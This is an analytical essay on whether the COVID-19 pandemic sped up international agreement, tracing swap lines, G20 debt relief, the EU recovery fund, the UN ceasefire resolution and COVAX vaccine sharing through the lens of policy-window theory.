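# COVID-19 as evidence on whether crises speed up international agreement

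## The claim that crises speed up agreement, and how to measure it

It is commonly believed that crises speed up agreement between states, and the response to COVID-19 is the largest recent test of that belief. The disease first appeared in China in 2019 and spread around the world within months. Official counts record more than 7 million deaths, and *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of between 19.2 and 36.3 million excess deaths. Governments responded with emergency financing and a scheme for sharing vaccines. They also amended the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on detecting, reporting and responding to disease that crosses borders, and on 20 May 2025 they adopted a Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Organization (WHO).

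The claim is that a severe shock shared by many states makes them reach a binding agreement sooner than they otherwise would. A binding agreement is an international text that creates legal obligations for the states that accept it, so declarations and voluntary pledges do not count. The usual example is the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, which led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked until then. During the pandemic, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a review body that WHO set up, called COVID-19 the "Chernobyl moment" of the twenty-first century, according to Medical Brief's *Independent COVID-19 response review*.

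People concerned with AI care whether crises speed up agreement because many of them expect a serious AI emergency to push governments into agreements they now refuse. Wilkinson and colleagues, for instance, think that binding coordination on AI is nearly impossible now, but that a crisis could make it possible if governments have prepared.

### Why a crisis might bring agreement closer

Wilkinson and colleagues briefly suggest that a crisis shortens the time for decisions, weakens vetoes and makes coordination look like the solution. The American political scientist John Kingdon gave a fuller account in a 1984 book on how issues reach a government's agenda. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes its three "streams". In the problem stream, people come to believe that policymakers ought to deal with a situation. In the policy stream, experts and officials develop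 solutions, and the strongest are technically sound and easy to carry out. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. Large change becomes possible when all three come together, a moment that Kingdon called a policy window and that DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting.

The streams run independently, so a crisis can advance some without advancing the others. A pandemic can make a problem undeniable within weeks, and it can shift politics because inaction now hurts leaders politically. But it doesn't supply the text of a treaty. If no workable text exists when the problem gets attention, somebody has to draft one while that attention fades.

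Kingdon calls a shock that pushes an issue to the front of the agenda a "focusing event". Thomas Birkland studied such events after accidents and natural disasters, and found in 1998 that they do not automatically open a policy window. According to Signé's account of the finding, much depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to act. In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, Birkland later criticised his own early models for including the attributes of the event but leaving out the state of the policy and politics streams. If that is right, the size of a disaster is a poor predictor of the agreement that follows it.

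Windows also close. Commons Library, a resource for campaigners, lists Kingdon's reasons:

- The problem seems to have gone away, or the crisis passes.
- People conclude that the effort is going nowhere.
- Key personnel change.
- No single proposal emerges as the one to back.

Wilkinson and colleagues add that a new crisis may replace the old one, and that interests the shock had disturbed become entrenched again. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as saying that those who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

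Kingdon was writing about the United States government. An international agreement needs the politics stream to be favorable in many countries at once, and those countries hold elections and change ministers at different times. Because a window can close in one country while it is still open in another, there is reason to expect international windows to be shorter than domestic ones, or at least harder to use.

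### Three claims that people run together

"Crises speed up agreement" can mean that a crisis starts negotiations, shortens them, or improves what states agree to. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Research on Kingdon's framework supports separating the start of a process from its conclusion. Signé describes a 2015 model by Herweg and colleagues that has two windows. In the "agenda window", a problem and a solution combine to produce a proposal. In the "decision window", political actors try to get the proposal adopted, and veto powers and party numbers matter. In Øvald's 2024 revision, the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, and the bargaining that follows involves different people who need different skills. A shock could easily open the agenda window and be long past by the time the decision window matters.

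The history of the IHR shows the opposite pattern. *Coronavirus* (Clift, 2020) reports that WHO's members had been negotiating a revision of the regulations "in a desultory fashion" since 1995. SARS, the first serious coronavirus outbreak, accelerated the talks in 2002 and 2003, and states reached final agreement in 2005. SARS therefore seems to have shortened a negotiation that was already seven years old.

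Whether a crisis improves an agreement is a separate question from whether it speeds one up, and speed may make the result worse. Negotiators can always finish sooner by leaving out or postponing whatever divides them. In May 2025, for example, states adopted the Pandemic Agreement but put off its annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines. The quality of an agreement also depends on who takes part. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, Wilkinson and colleagues write, regulators produced new banking rules, but lower-income economies that the crisis had hit had little say in them. The same paper treats COVID-19 as a cautionary tale, a crisis of enormous scale that left "little or no durable international architecture". That judgment is about quality and durability, so even if it is correct, the pandemic may still have started talks that would not otherwise have begun, or shortened them.

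Wilkinson and colleagues say that crises have not reliably produced good governance, though they frequently produce "governance of some kind". The paper doesn't give enough support for "frequently". Its three case studies (the financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19) were chosen for variety, so they cannot show how often a crisis leads to governance of any kind.

### How states make binding rules through WHO

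WHO is the United Nations' specialised agency for health. Its main decision-making body is the World Health Assembly, where delegates of all member states meet once a year. The Executive Board or a majority of members can also call a special session. The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives the Assembly two routes to binding law, which differ in what happens when a state does nothing.

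Articles 19 and 20 set out the treaty route. The Assembly can adopt a convention or agreement on any matter within WHO's competence by a two-thirds vote, but the text binds only those states that accept it under their own constitutional procedures. This formal consent is called ratification, and it usually requires domestic approval. Each member promises to "take action" on acceptance within eighteen months, but a state that declines need only send the Director-General a statement of its reasons, and a state that does not respond is not bound either.

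Under Articles 21 and 22 the Assembly can instead adopt regulations. These come into force for every member after due notice, except for members that reject them or enter reservations within the period stated in the notice. Here a state that stays silent is bound. The price of this convenience is a narrower scope. Regulations may cover only five subjects:

- sanitary and quarantine requirements and other procedures to prevent the international spread of disease
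- the naming of diseases, causes of death and public health practices
- standards for diagnostic procedures
- standards for the safety, purity and potency of medical products in international trade
- the advertising and labelling of such products

The World Health Assembly adopted the International Health Regulations (IHR) under Article 21 of the WHO Constitution. It can also make non-binding recommendations under Article 23 on any matter within WHO's competence.

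Under the IHR, WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern. Clift gives the definition as an "extraordinary event" that creates a public health risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. An emergency committee of outside experts gives advice, but the Director-General makes the final decision, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020). A declaration obliges countries to share information with WHO, but not to negotiate anything. Otherwise it serves as a signal, meant to prompt urgent action, raise money for poorer countries and draw funds into research on tests, treatments and vaccines.

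### Four intervals

A single figure for "how long agreement took" hides where the time went. Four intervals separate the stages.

| Interval | Begins with | Ends with | What mostly decides its length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shock to mandate | The shock | The formal decision to open negotiations on a text (the mandate) | Attention, and a shared view that a new text is worth having |
| Mandate to adoption | The mandate | Approval of the final text by the negotiating states (adoption) | Bargaining over content |
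| Adoption to entry into force | Adoption | The date from which the text binds the states that have accepted it | The legal route, and procedures at home |
| Entry into force to practical effect | Entry into force | The first time the text changes what governments or WHO actually do | Money, staff and willingness to comply |

The claim that crises start negotiations is about the time from shock to mandate, and the claim that crises shorten negotiations is about the time from mandate to adoption. No interval measures the quality of an agreement, so judging that requires reading the text to see who is bound to do what.

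The SARS revision has no interval from shock to mandate, because work on it began before the outbreak. A short gap between adoption and entry into force may have nothing to do with urgency. Regulations take effect after a notice period, while a treaty has to wait for ratifications, so an amendment to the IHR should take effect sooner after adoption than a treaty, even if governments care about both equally.

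The hardest date to establish is when an agreement takes practical effect. Signé stresses that adoption and implementation are distinct phases, with a gap between what a policy promises and what it achieves. A rule about reporting outbreaks may go unused for years until an outbreak occurs. If an agreement sets up a fund, researchers can at least look for the first payment.

### What would have happened anyway

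Whether five years from a shock to a final text is fast depends on how long states would have taken without the shock. Let *T* be the time they took, and *T*₀ the time the same states would have needed, counting from the same date, without the shock. The claim is that *T* is smaller than *T*₀. We can find *T* in the record, but nobody can observe *T*₀. It might be two years or twenty, or the states might never have agreed. *T* could also be larger than *T*₀, because a disaster can tie up the officials who would have negotiated, or lead governments to blame one another.

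Clift faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. On 11 March 2020 WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic, and within a week at least 16 countries announced lockdowns. WHO's announcement may not have caused the lockdowns, because the virus was already visibly spreading and Italy's national lockdown on 9 March may have alarmed other European governments more than anything WHO said. Clift finds it hard to believe that the announcement had no effect, but concedes that nobody can say for sure that it prompted the lockdowns.

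The few ways to estimate *T*₀ are all rough. One is to compare the same negotiation before and after a shock. The SARS case suits this method because the institution and the subject stayed the same, and talks that had drifted for seven years finished within about two years of the outbreak. But this is one case, and those talks might have been close to finishing anyway.

Another way is to look at how long similar texts took when there was no crisis. Amendments to WHO's Constitution are examples for the interval from adoption to entry into force. They need acceptance by two-thirds of the members. The four that WHO lists as in force, adopted by the Assemblies of 1973, 1976, 1986 and 1998, took between just under four and just over eight years to take effect. The last of them, which did little more than enlarge the Executive Board from 32 to 34 members, took seven. A fifth amendment, from 1965,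 had still not come into force when WHO printed the text. The threshold is high, so these figures probably overstate the wait for an ordinary treaty, but they show that governments can be very slow to ratify changes that hardly anyone opposes.

Comparison with other crises is the most popular method, but it has a selection problem. Crises that produced treaties are famous for having done so, so comparisons seldom include those that produced nothing. Researchers also need to rule out the possibility that agreement came quickly because a draft was ready, since it is easy to give the crisis all the credit when the two coincide. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A full draft had existed for years before political conditions allowed agreement, which then came relatively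 quickly.

### The starting date

All COVID-19 intervals that begin with the shock start on 30 January 2020, when WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency. The declaration was a formal act under the IHR, its date is undisputed, and it gave every member state official notice that the outbreak might call for a joint response. On the same day, Tedros called on the world to support poorer countries and ease access to tests and potential vaccines and treatments, according to *WHO declares Public Health Emergency on novel coronavirus* (2020), a notice from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

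There are three reasonable alternative starting dates. The timeline that WHO published in April 2020 (WHO, 2020) begins on 31 December 2019, when Wuhan's health commission reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. The second date is 22 January, when the emergency committee began its first meeting, which ended the next day without agreement. According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the Independent Panel later judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria by that date. The third is 11 March, which many people remember because WHO then used the word "pandemic", although Clift notes that the word had no widely accepted definition.

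The best argument for counting from 11 March is that WHO raised the alarm in January, before most of the harm. On 30 January it counted 7,818 confirmed cases worldwide, 82 of them outside China (a later WHO statement gives 98, with no deaths there). Few governments felt they were in a crisis then, so counting from January makes their response look about six weeks slower than counting from March. Declaration dates also need care in comparisons between outbreaks, because declaring an emergency is a judgement that people make under pressure. Critics accused WHO of overreacting to H1N1 influenza in 2009, and Clift suggests that this may have contributed to WHO declaring an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in 2014 only long after the outbreak had become a major crisis.

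The choice of start date hardly matters for the treaty. The earliest and latest candidates are 71 days apart, and the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement 1,937 days after the declaration, so switching dates changes the total by less than 4 per cent. The choice matters much more for the emergency measures of spring 2020. A decision taken on 15 April 2020 came eleven weeks after the declaration, but only five weeks after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.

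## What governments agreed within months of the outbreak

Central banks and governments reached several deals in the first six months of the emergency, and these are the best evidence that the pandemic sped up international agreement. The table lists four notable ones and counts the days from WHO's emergency declaration on 30 January 2020.

| Agreement | Date in 2020 | Days | Who had to consent | Did the instrument exist already? | Binding on states? |
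| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar swap lines | 15–19 March | 45–49 | The US Federal Reserve and each partner central bank | Yes | No treaty, only contracts between central banks |
| Suspension of poor countries' debt payments | 15 April | 76 | G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, and the Paris Club of creditors | Partly | No |
| World Health Assembly resolution | 19 May | 110 | WHO's member states, by consensus | Yes | No |
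| EU recovery fund | 21 July | 173 | All 27 EU leaders, then every member state by ratification | Partly | Yes, from June 2021 |

The only agreement of the four that bound states was also the slowest, and the fastest reused arrangements from an earlier crisis.

### Dollar swap lines

Banks worldwide borrow and lend in dollars. In March 2020 holders of dollars stopped parting with them, and the premium for borrowing them abroad rose to levels last seen in 2008. A foreign central bank cannot print dollars, but it can get them from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), through a swap line. The Fed swaps dollars for the other bank's currency, and the two later reverse the trade at the original exchange rate, with interest for the Fed. In the meantime the foreign central bank lends the dollars to commercial banks in its own country.

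On 15 March the Fed and the central banks of Canada, England, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area halved the interest margin on their existing dollar swap lines to 0.25 percentage points. They also added 84-day loans to the usual one-week ones. Four days later the Fed opened temporary lines with nine more central banks, six with limits of $60 billion each and three with limits of $30 billion each. According to *The Fed's Central Bank Swap Lines and FIMA Repo Facility* (Choi, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021), borrowing peaked at $449 billion in late May, and the Bank of Japan and the European Central Bank accounted for about 82 per cent of it.

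The swap lines seem to have worked. *The Fed's Dollar Liquidity Swap Lines* (Wells 2024) reports research by New York Fed economists, who found that the premium for dollars in the five places with permanent lines stopped widening when the central banks announced on 20 March that they would lend daily instead of weekly. The premium began to narrow when the first daily loans settled, and by early June it had returned to its pre-pandemic level. The Fed was also intervening heavily in American markets in March, so the swap lines were probably not the only cause.

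Very little of this required diplomacy. Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020) explains that the Fed created the nine new lines under its ordinary authority for market operations and did not need its emergency powers. No parliament had to vote. The five older lines had been permanent since October 2013, and all nine temporary partners had held lines during the financial crisis of 2007–09. In that crisis, the Fed began with two partners in late 2007 and needed much of 2008 to reach 14, whereas in 2020 all 14 lines were available within four days. This preparation probably explains a good part of the difference, but not all of it, because the earlier crisis built up more gradually.

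The swap lines also cost the United States almost nothing. The fixed exchange rate protects the Fed if the dollar rises, and the foreign central bank bears the loss if a commercial bank defaults. The lines had a domestic benefit too, and the Federal Reserve's *Coordinated Central Bank Action to Enhance the Provision of U.S. Dollar Liquidity* (2020) justified the measures by their effect on credit to households and businesses "both domestically and abroad".

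Most of the world's central banks had no swap line. Ricardo Reis, an economist at the London School of Economics, told Wells that the Fed has to be sure the other side can repay. Before the pandemic a governor of the Reserve Bank of India had described his country's exclusion as "virtual apartheid". On 31 March the Fed offered a partial substitute that let other central banks temporarily exchange US government bonds for dollars, but it helped only those that owned such bonds.

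### Suspension of poor countries' debt payments

On 15 April the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed to let the poorest countries postpone payments on debts to other governments, as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had urged. The Debt Service Suspension Initiative (DSSI) was open to 73 countries and ran from May 2020 to December 2021. The Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments, had rescheduled debt before, but this time China, a major lender outside the club, accepted the same term sheet.

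The G20's *Communiqué* (2020) used firmer wording for governments than for other creditors. All official bilateral creditors "will participate", but only in ways "consistent with their national laws and internal procedures". The ministers only called on private creditors to join on comparable terms and asked development banks to explore their options.

According to the World Bank's *Debt Service Suspension Initiative* (2022), 48 of the 73 eligible countries took part in the initiative, and creditors suspended an estimated $12.9 billion in debt payments. Only one private creditor joined. Paris Club members contributed about $4.6 billion of the total. *China's External Debt Renegotiations After Zambia*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, cites an estimate that China deferred $8.2 billion. That would be nearly two-thirds of the total, although Chinese lenders held only about 30 per cent of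 the claims on participating countries. Rhodium Group also finds that a handful of countries received most of the relief.

The World Bank gives several reasons why eligible countries hesitated:

- Some owed little or nothing to other governments, so they had little to gain.
- Some feared that applying would make them look less creditworthy, though the World Bank later found limited evidence of any effect on credit ratings.
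- Several worried that stopping payments before they had signed agreements with each creditor would put them in default.
- Some had commercial loans with cross-default clauses, under which a missed payment on one debt can trigger default on another.

Relief was modest, averaging 0.5 per cent of GDP in the participating countries in 2020, while their spending on COVID-19 averaged 1.6 per cent. Debt Justice's *How the G20 debt suspension initiative benefits private lenders* (2021) covers 46 applicants up to June 2021. Creditors suspended $10.3 billion of these countries' debt payments and cancelled $0.6 billion, but the countries still paid $36.4 billion. Private lenders received $14.9 billion, more than any other group of creditors, and suspended 0.2 per cent of the payments due to them. Debt Justice campaigns for debt cancellation, but the World Bank's account of private participation is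 consistent with its findings on private lenders.

Brautigam and Huang (2023), in *Integrating China into Multilateral Debt Relief*, nevertheless judge the DSSI a success, with some caveats, after more than 100 interviews. They assess whether China and the older creditors could act together, and the G20 did well on that. It did poorly on Debt Justice's measure, which is how much money stayed in poor countries.

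### The World Health Assembly resolution

The World Health Assembly met by video on 18 and 19 May 2020 and adopted a resolution on the pandemic by consensus, with more than 130 co-sponsors. The resolution called for fair access to tests, treatments and vaccines and described widespread immunisation against COVID-19 as a global public good. The United States let the resolution pass but dissociated itself from some passages, including those on intellectual property.

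The resolution was a recommendation, so it did not oblige anyone to share anything. COVAX, which international health organisations launched in the same months, took on the job of buying vaccines for many countries at once. The resolution's clearest product was an independent evaluation of the response. The Director-General set up the Independent Panel to carry it out, as the resolution requested, and the panel reported in May 2021. Later that month the Assembly considered the report and called a special session on a possible treaty.

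### The EU recovery fund

The EU agreement is the strongest evidence that crises speed up agreement, because it was large and binding and reversed a long-standing refusal to borrow jointly. Germany and other northern members had rejected common borrowing during the eurozone debt crisis a decade earlier, and did so again in March 2020, when nine EU leaders proposed it. On 18 May, Germany changed course and joined France in proposing that the EU borrow €500 billion to fund grants for the worst-hit regions and sectors.

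Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden wanted loans rather than grants. After more than four days of talks, the 27 EU leaders agreed on 21 July to create a fund of €750 billion in 2018 prices, with €390 billion in grants and €360 billion in loans. The four countries also obtained larger rebates on their contributions to the EU budget.

The EU had borrowed before, though never on this scale or to pay for grants, and its treaties provided a legal basis. Its seven-year budget was due to expire at the end of 2020, and a summit in February had failed to agree on the next one, so some budget deal was coming that year anyway. The pandemic added the common debt, which hardly anyone had expected from those talks.

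After the leaders reached their deal, Hungary and Poland blocked it for several weeks in late 2020 because they objected to a rule linking EU money to the rule of law. Every member state then had to ratify the decision that allowed the borrowing. That decision entered into force on 1 June 2021, 488 days after WHO's declaration, and the first payments followed in August. National budgets and the European Central Bank had to support the countries hit hardest in spring 2020 for the first year and a half.

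### Export bans and closed borders

France and Germany restricted exports of protective equipment in early March 2020, even to other EU members. By late April, the World Trade Organization (WTO) had counted 80 countries and customs territories with pandemic-related export bans or limits. The political scientist Jennifer Welsh (2022), in *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, writes that high-income countries defied trade rules by imposing such restrictions. That may be too strong, since WTO law allows temporary export limits to relieve critical shortages. But the bans clearly disadvantaged countries that could not make their own supplies. The G20 had pledged to keep trade moving but did not call for an end to the bans.

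To settle a dispute among its members, the EU introduced a common licensing scheme in mid-March for exports of protective equipment to countries outside the bloc, and members began to lift their bans on exports to one another. They had agreed on a rule within weeks, but it moved the restriction to the EU's outer border.

Governments also restricted travel without coordinating. On 30 January WHO's emergency committee advised against limits on travel or trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreign nationals who had recently been in China, and by late April almost every country had some restriction in place. The IHR allow states to go further than WHO recommends if they explain their reasons, so ignoring the advice was not in itself a breach. Welsh adds that WHO's early advice later "proved problematic". So although the closures are good evidence that governments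 acted alone, they are weaker evidence that governments acted wrongly.

### The ceasefire resolution

On 23 March 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for a global ceasefire so that aid and medical care could reach people in war zones. By early April, he said, armed groups in almost a dozen countries had responded positively. The Security Council did not back the appeal until 1 July, 100 days later.

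The delay came mostly from disputes over what the resolution would mention besides the ceasefire. Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) reports that none of the 15 members fundamentally opposed the ceasefire call once the text exempted counter-terrorism operations. The United States first demanded the phrase "Wuhan virus", a demand that had already prevented a joint statement by the G7 foreign ministers on 25 March. After President Donald Trump suspended funding for WHO in April, American officials refused even a passing reference to the organisation. China wanted WHO in the text and resisted any criticism of its own handling of the outbreak.

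Diplomats in New York reached a compromise in May that referred to WHO indirectly, but the United States rejected it. *Security Council Fails on Global Ceasefire* (Webb, 2020) dates the reported American block to 8 May. The final text refers to WHO only by mentioning a General Assembly resolution that names it.

The Security Council's unanimous resolution called for a pause in fighting of at least 90 days (United Nations, *Security Council Underlines Support for Secretary-General’s Global Ceasefire Appeal*, 2020). A month later, Crisis Group, which works on preventing wars, judged that the resolution's practical effects had been "all but nil". Only one armed group, Colombia's National Liberation Army, had cited it when offering to stop fighting, and the Colombian government rejected the offer. Many of the groups that welcomed Guterres's appeal had resumed fighting while the Council argued.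 A faster resolution might not have kept them from doing so, but April was the best time to test whether it could.

The Council had acted faster on Ebola, a much smaller epidemic. In September 2014 it unanimously adopted a resolution on the outbreak in West Africa, six weeks after WHO declared an emergency. For COVID-19 it took 153 days from the declaration. The United States led the Ebola response and worked with China on it. The UN also had peacekeepers and aid staff in the affected countries for the Council to direct.

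### Coordination and cooperation

Welsh distinguishes between coordination and cooperation. Coordination means that states and other important actors agree on a rule or standard to guide their behaviour. Cooperation is more demanding, and depends on repeated dealings and on incentives for each party to contribute to a collective goal. Contributing usually means giving something up, so a rough test of cooperation is whether a government gave up anything of value for the benefit of others. In Welsh's view, coordination developed as the pandemic went on, but substantive political cooperation "remained elusive".

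On 11 January 2020, scientists posted the first genome of the virus online, a day before the Chinese authorities officially shared sequences. Vaccine developers started working from it within days. Welsh points out that China had no duty to share genetic sequence data under the International Health Regulations (IHR), so the speed was not the result of a binding agreement. Scientists already had databases for such data and were used to sharing it. A sequence also remains just as useful to its owner after others copy it, whereas governments competed for masks because a box can protect only one hospital's staff.

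The swap lines also fit this pattern, since central banks agreed on a price and a timetable, the Fed took almost no risk, and the American economy gained. Most of the $5 trillion that G20 leaders promised in late March to inject into the world economy likewise consisted of national measures that each government took largely for its own benefit.

The DSSI is a harder test, because creditors did wait for their money. The terms were neutral in net present value, so interest made up for the delay, but creditors would still lose if the rate was too low for the risk that the debtor never pays. If they charged 3 per cent when the risk justified 5, a three-year delay would cost them 5.6 per cent of the sum in present value, or about $0.7 billion on the whole $12.9 billion. These rates are only an illustration, but they suggest that creditors made a real but small contribution. Rhodium Group notes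 that the terms matched what creditors already preferred, which made it easier for China to join. On this reading, the DSSI was mostly coordination. Contributing was optional for private lenders, and almost none did. Chinese banks came to regard the other lenders as free riders, which reinforced their later resistance to reducing debts outright.

The EU fund is a counterexample to the simple claim that crises produce coordination but not cooperation. Its grants are a transfer, since the EU will repay the borrowing from a common budget to which richer members contribute more. The fund does fit Welsh's account of the conditions for cooperation, because EU governments bargain constantly, share a budget and courts, and could compensate reluctant members with rebates. France and Germany, which had kept masks from their neighbours in March, proposed the fund in May. They faced the same pandemic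 in both months, but in March they had an immediate shortage and no common stock to draw on, while in May they could use an institution that spread the cost over decades.

The ceasefire resolution doesn't fit the distinction well. It required almost nothing of the Security Council's members, so it should have been easy to agree on, but it took longer than the DSSI, which had a financial cost. Rivalry between the United States and China can't be the whole reason, because both belonged to the G20 and accepted the debt deal on 15 April, the day after Trump announced the suspension of WHO's funding. The finance ministers, however, could write their text without mentioning WHO or who was to blame for the pandemic. In the Security Council, the United States and China most wanted to win on those points, and either could veto the result.

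## COVAX and the vaccine patent waiver

Sharing vaccines was a harder test of governments' willingness to give something up than debt relief was. Doses were scarce for most of 2021, so a government that let another country go first left some of its own people unprotected for longer. Governments and health organisations tried to widen access in two ways. COVAX acted as one large buyer in the existing market. India and South Africa tried to change that market by asking the WTO to suspend patents and related rights so that more factories could make vaccines, tests and medicines.

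### How COVAX worked

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine and poorer ones waited for leftover doses. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that the designers of COVAX wanted to avoid a repeat. The evaluation was commissioned by the board of Gavi, an alliance of governments, international organisations and private donors that pays for vaccines in poorer countries.

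COVAX began in late April 2020, about twelve weeks after WHO declared the emergency. It was the vaccine arm of the ACT-Accelerator, a wider effort on tests, treatments and vaccines that WHO, the European Commission and France launched, as *Between the High Ideals and Reality* recounts. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) describes how four organisations divided the work:

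- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, invested in candidate vaccines and in manufacturing.
- Gavi designed and ran the purchasing arm, the COVAX Facility.
- WHO advised on policy and allocation, and assessed vaccines for emergency use.
- UNICEF, the UN children's agency, bought and shipped doses, syringes and refrigeration equipment.

Governments joined COVAX by signing agreements, without first having to negotiate or ratify a treaty. By the end of 2020, 190 countries and territories had signed (Gavi, 2023).

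Members fell into two groups. High-income and upper-middle-income countries were mostly self-financing, which meant they made an up-front payment and promised to buy their allotted doses once a vaccine was available. Another 92 countries and territories, most of them poorer, could receive doses that donors paid for through a fund called the COVAX Advance Market Commitment. Gavi launched the fund on 4 June 2020. COVAX planned to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021, with about 950 million for each group and the rest in reserve.

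Gavi spent the money through advance purchase agreements, in which a buyer commits to a vaccine before anyone knows whether it works. The manufacturer can use that commitment to justify building capacity early. Because most candidates might fail, COVAX spread its purchases over many of them, eventually securing deals for more than 4 billion doses of ten candidates.

The benefit of joining a vaccine pool depends on how many candidates a country has already bought. If each candidate has an even chance of working, independently of the others, a country that has bought one has a 50 percent risk of ending up with no working vaccine, and joining a pool of ten cuts that risk to about one in a thousand. A country that has bought six has a risk of only one in 64 before it joins. Real candidates were not independent, since many targeted the same part of the virus, but countries that had already bought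 several still had less to gain from joining. COVAX therefore offered the least to the richest buyers, although it most needed them to contribute money and limit their own purchases.

The last step was allocation. Under WHO's framework, every member would first receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20 per cent of its people, roughly its health workers and those at highest risk. After that, need would count for more. Cooper and colleagues find that no two allocation rounds in 2021 worked in the same way. COVAX broadly followed the proportional rule until the seventh round, in September, and ignored doses that countries had obtained elsewhere, so a country with ample supplies of its own could receive as many COVAX doses per head as a country with none. From that round on, COVAX gave more weight to countries with low coverage.

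The 20 per cent limit didn't apply equally either. Self-financing members could request doses for up to half of their populations, while donors initially paid for doses for only 20 per cent of people in the subsidised countries.

### Why members could still buy their own vaccines

*International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* explains that self-financing countries could join COVAX and still sign their own contracts with manufacturers, and that COVAX encouraged them to treat membership as insurance in case those purchases failed.

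Gavi had little power to insist on more. By the time it finished designing COVAX, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had all indicated that they would not buy through the scheme, according to Cooper and colleagues. Other rich countries would probably have stayed out too if joining had meant giving up their own contracts. The United Kingdom pressed Gavi to include self-financing members, and Gavi then let them choose an "optional" arrangement that allowed them to turn down particular vaccines. Many people the evaluators consulted thought this arrangement was unfair, but it kept several influential donors in the scheme, and some of them linked their donations to the arrangement.

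Separate purchases can hurt a pooled buyer. Suppose one manufacturer makes 100 million doses a month and supplies buyers in the order they signed. A group of rich countries with 150 million people needs 300 million doses to give everyone two. COVAX also wants 300 million.

| Rich countries' orders ahead of COVAX | COVAX receives its first doses in | COVAX receives its last doses in |
| --- | --- | --- |
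| None | Month 1 | Month 3 |
| 300 million (what they need) | Month 4 | Month 6 |
| 600 million (twice what they need) | Month 7 | Month 9 |

The second 300 million doses are insurance against the failure of some other vaccine. If no vaccine fails, they protect almost no one in the rich countries but still delay COVAX by three months. The delay is the same if the manufacturer divides each month's output in proportion to orders instead of filling them in sequence. COVAX then gets 50 million doses a month and finishes in month 6 if the rich countries order what they need, or gets 33 million a month and finishes in month 9 if they order double.

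Defenders of early purchases can reply that large orders pay for factories. If the order for the extra 300 million doses in the example pays for a second production line before deliveries start, output rises to 200 million a month and COVAX receives its first doses in month 4, as it would have without the extra order. So the harm depends on how quickly manufacturers can expand, and in early 2021 they could not expand quickly enough to meet demand.

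It is uncertain how far COVAX's place in the queue explains its delays. Gavi argues that it started with no cash reserves and so could not sign early contracts on the scale it wanted. Donors needed time to approve their contributions, and COVAX had raised only $2 billion for vaccines by November 2020. Cooper and colleagues accept that Gavi was short of money, but say it is unclear whether this strongly affected when it signed deals, and whether signing dates largely determined delivery dates. Manufacturers did not have to show buyers their place in the queue, and the evaluators recommend that future contracts require this.

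### The delivery record

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 December 2020 | A British patient receives the first COVID-19 vaccination outside a clinical trial |
| January 2021 | India administers the first doses supplied through COVAX |
| 24 February 2021 | Ghana receives the first international COVAX delivery |
| Late March 2021 | India halts vaccine exports |
| Early April 2021 | COVAX has delivered 38 million doses to 100 countries |
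| Late November 2021 | Indian deliveries to COVAX resume |
| End of 2021 | COVAX has delivered just under 1 billion doses to 144 countries, against a target of 2 billion |
| 31 December 2023 | COVAX closes after delivering nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories |

COVAX's first deliveries came quickly, given that poor countries usually wait years for new vaccines. Gavi counts 39 days between the first vaccination in a rich country and the first COVAX-supplied vaccination in a poorer one. That figure depends on doses used in India, where COVAX's main supplier is based. The first international shipment reached Ghana after 78 days.

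COVAX's main supplier was the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence and was due to provide most of the doses planned for subsidised countries in early 2021. When a severe wave of infections hit India that spring, the government kept the institute's output at home, and COVAX had no comparable source. Gavi and the Gates Foundation had invested in the institute's capacity so that it could supply poorer countries. Cooper and colleagues point out that this capacity also let the Indian government buy more vaccine during the export ban than it otherwise could have. India, itself a lower-middle-income country, badly needed those doses, but they did not help countries that had no other supplier.

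COVAX deliveries stayed small and irregular until the middle of 2021, rose slowly in the third quarter and increased sharply in the fourth. By then the United States had arranged a large purchase from Pfizer, and other rich countries were donating surplus doses. Subsidised countries received 833 million doses in 2021, about 88 per cent of their target, but many of these arrived in the last weeks of the year. By 8 December 2021, high-income countries had fully vaccinated about 69 per cent of their people and low-income countries less than 4 per cent.

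Some donated doses arrived so close to their expiry date that health services had little time to use them. An official at Côte d'Ivoire's health ministry told RTI International's evaluators that vaccines sometimes arrived a month before they expired. In Indonesia, such doses arrived in Jakarta and officials sent them mainly to nearby areas, so more remote regions missed out. Cooper and colleagues add that donors could count the cost of donated doses as development aid, which made it easier for them to avoid accountability for having bought too many.

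Money to administer the vaccines also came late. Gavi had expected other organisations, notably the World Bank, to finance most of this work. Gavi itself approved $775 million in June 2021, but little of that reached countries before the end of the year.

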